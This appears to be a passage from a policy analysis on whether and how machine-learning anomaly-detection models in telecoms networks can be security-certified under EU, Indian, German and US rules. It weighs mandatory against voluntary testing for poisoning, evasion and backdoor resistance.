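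Under the proposal, a certificate could cover a vendor's technical controls, but any wider judgement about the vendor's trustworthiness would fall under the supply-chain rules. That division is awkward for machine learning because no test can rule out every backdoor, so a buyer has to rely partly on the vendor's honesty. The proposal was still under debate in May 2026, when the industry association DIGITALEUROPE urged legislators to make the certification framework "useful" (*EU cybersecurity rules*, 2026).

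### Does any EU law yield a certificate yet?

The 2026 Action Plan provides for an EU organisation to evaluate AI models, including their cybersecurity risks, from 2027, but it does not announce a certification scheme for AI. The European Commission states that this organisation "will not be a conformity assessment body", so it could not certify the abnormal-device model.

The plan also includes a testing platform, due by the end of 2026, where operators of critical infrastructure can try out AI for cybersecurity. Participants would use their own tools and remain responsible for their methods. The platform could help a mobile operator choose a detector, but two participants might test the same model differently, so the results would not be a sound basis for a certificate.

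| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | What an NWDAF vendor could obtain | Evidence about the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | High-risk duties for infrastructure start in December 2027 | Probably nothing, because the abnormal-device model is not high-risk | None |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Applies in full from December 2027 | A declaration of conformity, with an outside assessment for some categories | No specific test |
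| EUCC | In operation | A product certificate | Only if the vendor includes claims about the model |
| EU 5G scheme | Planned | Nothing yet | None if it uses the current SCAS documents |
| Action Plan | Adopted in July 2026 | No certificate | Possible trials on the testing platform |

A vendor can seek an EU certificate for a product that contains machine learning, but no EU scheme has a ready-made test of whether a telecoms model resists poisoning, evasion or backdoors.

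### India, Germany and the United States

India has gone furthest in making the telecoms method compulsory. According to Nair, its national requirements use both the general SCAS catalogue and the catalogues for individual network functions. The National Centre for Communication Security, a government body, designates laboratories and issues certificates, and the government makes certification mandatory for one class of equipment after another. If India adopted the NWDAF's SCAS in this way, the tests in it would become binding, but none of them covers machine-learning models. India's own standards on AI fairness and robustness are voluntary.

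Germany's national version of NESAS adds a certifier, the BSI. A laboratory tests the product, then the BSI reviews the laboratory's work and decides whether to issue a certificate. The scheme itself is voluntary, but a 2021 reform of German telecoms law introduced a duty to certify critical components, so Germany has the laws that an ML scheme would need. The BSI has also published guidance on training data and on cloud AI services, so it probably has more relevant expertise than most telecoms certifiers. But its NESAS certificates are based on the same SCAS tests.

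The United States relies partly on excluding suppliers. Since 2022 the Federal Communications Commission has refused to authorise new equipment from Huawei and ZTE on national security grounds. That may reduce the risk of a dishonest vendor, but it provides no evidence about the remaining vendors' machine-learning models.

A certificate from one country is not automatically valid in another. An EU certificate is valid in every member state. An EU scheme also replaces national schemes covering the same products, so the planned 5G scheme could replace Germany's. India's rules require an Indian certificate. Under the international Common Criteria arrangement, countries recognise each other's certificates only up to the second of seven assurance levels, unless the evaluation follows a jointly agreed profile.

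Besides the legal obstacles, machine learning adds a technical one. An encryption test should give the same result in Germany and India, but a detection rate measured on German meters may not hold for Indian ones. Countries could recognise each other's tests of the model file and the surrounding software, and require a shorter test on local traffic.

### Mandatory, voluntary or later

The best argument for making certification mandatory is that the public results of NESAS, the voluntary scheme, still include no analytics function after more than six years. A vendor that pays for ML testing may also lose a sale to a cheaper rival that doesn't. Operators don't suffer all the harm from a bad model, since hijacked meters can attack companies that have no contract with the operator. Once a suitable EU scheme exists, governments could make certification mandatory quickly, because the EU's NIS2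 Directive already allows them to require important organisations to use certified products.

A mandate could leave operators with older and weaker models while vendors wait for a laboratory. If 20 vendors each needed a 40-day evaluation, one laboratory with two teams, together providing 480 days of evaluation a year, would need 20 months. A law could also lock in a pass mark that attackers soon learn to beat. Supporters of a mandate can answer that governments could phase it in, as India does, and set the technical values in a document that is easier to revise.

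Under a voluntary scheme, operators can demand tests without waiting for legislation. Leadbeater urges them to make NESAS participation a condition of their tenders. A large operator could require the evasion test in its next contract and raise the pass mark in the one after that. Smaller operators could then use the same test report. But someone has to require the tests first, and few operators seem to have done so. A government could go first by requiring them for its own networks.

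The European Parliament and Council delayed the AI Act's high-risk duties largely because standards and national assessment arrangements were not ready, which gives some support for waiting to introduce ML certificates. An immature certificate could also do harm if an operator relied on it and let a weak model disconnect devices without human approval.

Tests improve partly because laboratories use them. Leadbeater reports that by 2023, laboratories, regulators and members of the NESAS Group had found inconsistencies and gaps in the SCAS documents, which led to proposed changes to the general catalogue, TS 33.117. If SA3 waited for perfect ML tests, it would lose this source of corrections. Some ML tests are ready to use, such as offering the product an altered model file or sending too many records from one device.

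A voluntary trial, in which laboratories publish error rates before any government makes a pass mark compulsory, is the better starting point for tests of a model's behaviour. The case for making the file and access tests compulsory is already stronger, because they have clear results and need little ML expertise.
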